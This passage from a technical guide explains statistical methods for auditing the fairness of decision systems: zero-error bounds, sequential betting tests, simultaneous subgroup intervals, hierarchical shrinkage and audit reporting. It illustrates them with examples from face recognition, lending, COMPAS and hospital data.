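To certify every stratum, the auditor can require each one to pass at the 5% level. As with the two one-sided tests, no correction is necessary, because the system has to pass every time. But this requirement reduces power. Suppose six departments each admit half of their applicants and treat both groups equally. For an 80% chance that all six pass at a 10-point margin, each department needs about 700 people per group, or 4,200 per group in total. Few small audits have that many people. An auditor who can certify only the average should say so and list the strata where a large gap remains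 possible.

### When no errors occur

When errors are rare, the auditor may have none to compare. If each of n independent people has probability r of suffering an error, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so this is the upper 95% bound on the error rate when no errors are seen, a result known as the rule of three. If no errors occur among 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 people.

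In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 trial, nobody had a false alert at a threshold of 0.64. The table shows what that result rules out in each group.

| Group | People | Upper 95% bound on the share with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 3.0% |
| Black | 111 | 2.7% |
| White | 170 | 1.7% |

The bounds apply to the trial's conditions, including its very large watchlist. They count people and not passes, for the reason given earlier.

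The trial therefore gives good evidence that the gap between Black and White people in this test was below 3 percentage points, since neither group's false alert rate is likely to be above 3%. It gives no information about the ratio of the two rates. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in each group would have a false alert, the laboratory would have needed about 3,000 volunteers per group with no false alerts, or about 4,700 per group with one false alert in each.

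The same rule applies to records from real deployments. Essex Police had no false matches in 353,000 scans, so the upper bound on the false match rate is about 1 in 118,000 if the scans were independent.

### Tests that can stop at any time

An auditor who tests after every batch of records and stops at the first significant result will raise far too many false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that allows continuous checking.

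An auditor who suspects that a lender favours group A over group B can test this with an imaginary bet. She starts with $1 and looks at applicants in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair of decisions, she stakes half her money on A. Her money grows by half if only A's applicant gets a loan, shrinks by half if only B's does, and otherwise stays the same. If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, her money neither grows nor shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. She can therefore check after every pair and reject fairness as soon as she has $20.

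If the lender approves 65% of group A and 35% of group B, this takes 35 to 40 pairs on average. An ordinary fixed-sample test needs about 40 people per group for 80% power, so betting doesn't remove the need for data. The 35 to 40 pairs also assume that the bettor guessed the direction correctly. In the actual method, she starts without a stake and adjusts its size and direction as results come in, which takes longer.

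Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests sometimes found unfairness sooner, but only with false alarm rates above about 50%. With a correction, they were usually slower than betting. Betting also kept its false alarm rate under control when a model that had been fair for 400 steps became unfair. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the bettor fixes each stake before seeing the decisions and the applicants are a random sample of their groups. If the sample isn't random, the auditor has to know at least approximately how the sampling differed.

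A version with a tolerance splits the money between two bets, one on each group, and rejects the null hypothesis if either bet shows a gap above the tolerance. In both versions, the null hypothesis is that the system is fair enough, so neither test can show that it is.

#### Stopping for a pass

The auditor can certify fairness by betting against large gaps. Two bettors start with $1 each. One wagers that A's approval rate is less than 10 points above B's, and the other that B's is less than 10 points above A's. The lender passes once both have reached $20, possibly at different times. Koobs and Koning derive sequential equivalence tests on the same principle. Each bettor's money is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor can multiply e-values from independent audits, so if two small audits with the same margin turn $1 into $4 and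 $5, together they give the $20 needed to reject the null hypothesis.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit that can conclude either that a model's gap is tolerable or that it isn't. The auditor submits one profile at a time and compares how well the decisions fit two explanations, the best-fitting gap within the tolerance and the best-fitting gap outside it. The audit stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other or the query budget runs out. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the audit often reached no verdict within a realistic budget. Access to the model's scores reduced the number of queries in some audits but helped little near the tolerance. The stopping thresholds don't guarantee exact error rates, so the betting approach is safer for certification.

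### Bounds for many subgroups at once

Certifying many subgroups gives an auditor more chances to certify one wrongly. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate intervals that should all be correct at once in, for example, 95% of audits:

1. Estimate the disparity for every subgroup.
2. Draw a new sample from the records with replacement, and estimate the disparities again.
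3. Scale each subgroup's change to allow for its size, and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest change stays below 95% of the time.
5. Convert that value back to each subgroup's scale, and use it as the margin of error.

This method needs less data than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for overlap between groups. For example, if a sample of women is unrepresentative by chance, the women under 25 in it will often be unrepresentative too.

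The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation, all the bounds were supposed to be correct in 90% of trials. They were all correct in 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 records, and in about 88% with 800 or 1,600. The error rate at 200 records was 19%, almost twice the permitted 10%, though Cherian and Candès call the shortfall minimal. With 100 records, the bounds also certified only 15% of the subgroups that deserved a certificate, compared with 74% with 1,600.

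The method was more informative on COMPAS. The company behind that system had defended it by citing the lack of a significant racial difference in predictive parity. Cherian and Candès analysed 2,525 defendants whom it rated high-risk and found, with 90% confidence, that the share who reoffended was at least 1.9 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among White ones. This supports the company's claim that a high-risk rating was no less accurate for Black defendants, using a bound instead of a non-significant result. The simultaneous intervals confirmed the claim for several Black subgroups but not for all.

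They use the looser Benjamini-Hochberg correction at a 10% level to flag possible unfairness, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. By this standard, nearly every group of defendants under 25 had a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Hierarchical models treat the subgroups' rates as related, so each estimate also draws on the other groups. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

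overall rate + w × (group's observed rate − overall rate),

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n). Here τ is the typical spread of true rates between groups, σ²/n is the sampling variance of the group's own rate, and n is the group's size.

Suppose a hospital programme selects 20% of patients overall, and true rates typically differ between groups by 5 points. If it selects three of six patients in a small group, the observed rate is 50%, but w, the weight on that rate, is 0.09 and the estimate is 23%. If it selects 300 of 600 patients, w is 0.90 and the estimate is 47%. Under this model, the result for six patients counts as mostly noise, so the estimate stays near 20% even if the programme really does select that group at 50%.

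*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a hierarchical logistic regression gave more stable estimates than alternative methods, particularly when data were very sparse. The regression by Herlihy and colleagues described earlier gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than separate analyses did, and its intervals still contained the true value about as often as intended. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data. A Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

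These gains are useful for estimating a rate or deciding which groups need more data. They are a weaker basis for certifying that a system is fair enough, because the model itself pulls the groups' rates together. An auditor who uses such an interval in an equivalence test should show that the group would still pass under a larger assumed spread between groups. Even with the regression, the intervals for false negative rates in the hospital data remained wide and mostly overlapped. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small, not that the system performed equally well for everyone.

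### What should an audit report state?

The auditor should write down the criterion, the strata, the margin, the test and its significance level before looking at the decisions by group. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, also ruled out in advance treating a non-significant difference as equivalence. For audits that query a live system, Huang and Hooker recommend submitting all queries within a short period, in case the firm updates the model, recording the model version and keeping the complete data.

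With the results, the auditor should publish the counts in every stratum, so that readers can run other tests and see which strata are informative. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* recommends giving the interval and the margin together, because readers can then see the direction of any remaining difference and whether another margin would change the verdict. For the loan table, with a margin of 10 points, the report could look like this:

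| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Loan decision independent of group within income bands |
| Test | Two one-sided tests of the overall gap, each at the 5% level |
| Loans, higher band | 8 of 10 in A, 5 of 10 in B |
| Loans, lower band | 5 of 10 in A, 2 of 10 in B |
| Smallest gap an ordinary test would detect with 80% power | About 41 points |
| 90% interval | 4 to 51 points in favour of A, ignoring income bands |
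| Verdict | Insufficient information |

The criterion refers to income bands, but the test does not account for them, so even a pass would not have shown that the system was fair within each band.

Some recent methods still offer only two verdicts. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, test whether a ranking depends on a protected attribute, both overall and after accounting for relevant qualifications. If neither test finds dependence, the ranking passes the audit. Even a heavily biased ranking could easily pass if it included only a dozen people. When the overall test finds dependence but the conditional test does not, they suggest the better wording "no evidence of residual use".

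A verdict of insufficient information should lead to collecting more data or to a decision under a stated burden of proof. An auditor who adds records to the original sample and repeats the equivalence test gives an unfair system a second chance to pass. If the auditor plans for two tests and runs each at the 2.5% level, the total chance of wrongly passing an unfair system is at most 5%. The lender's second test would need several hundred more applicants from each group.
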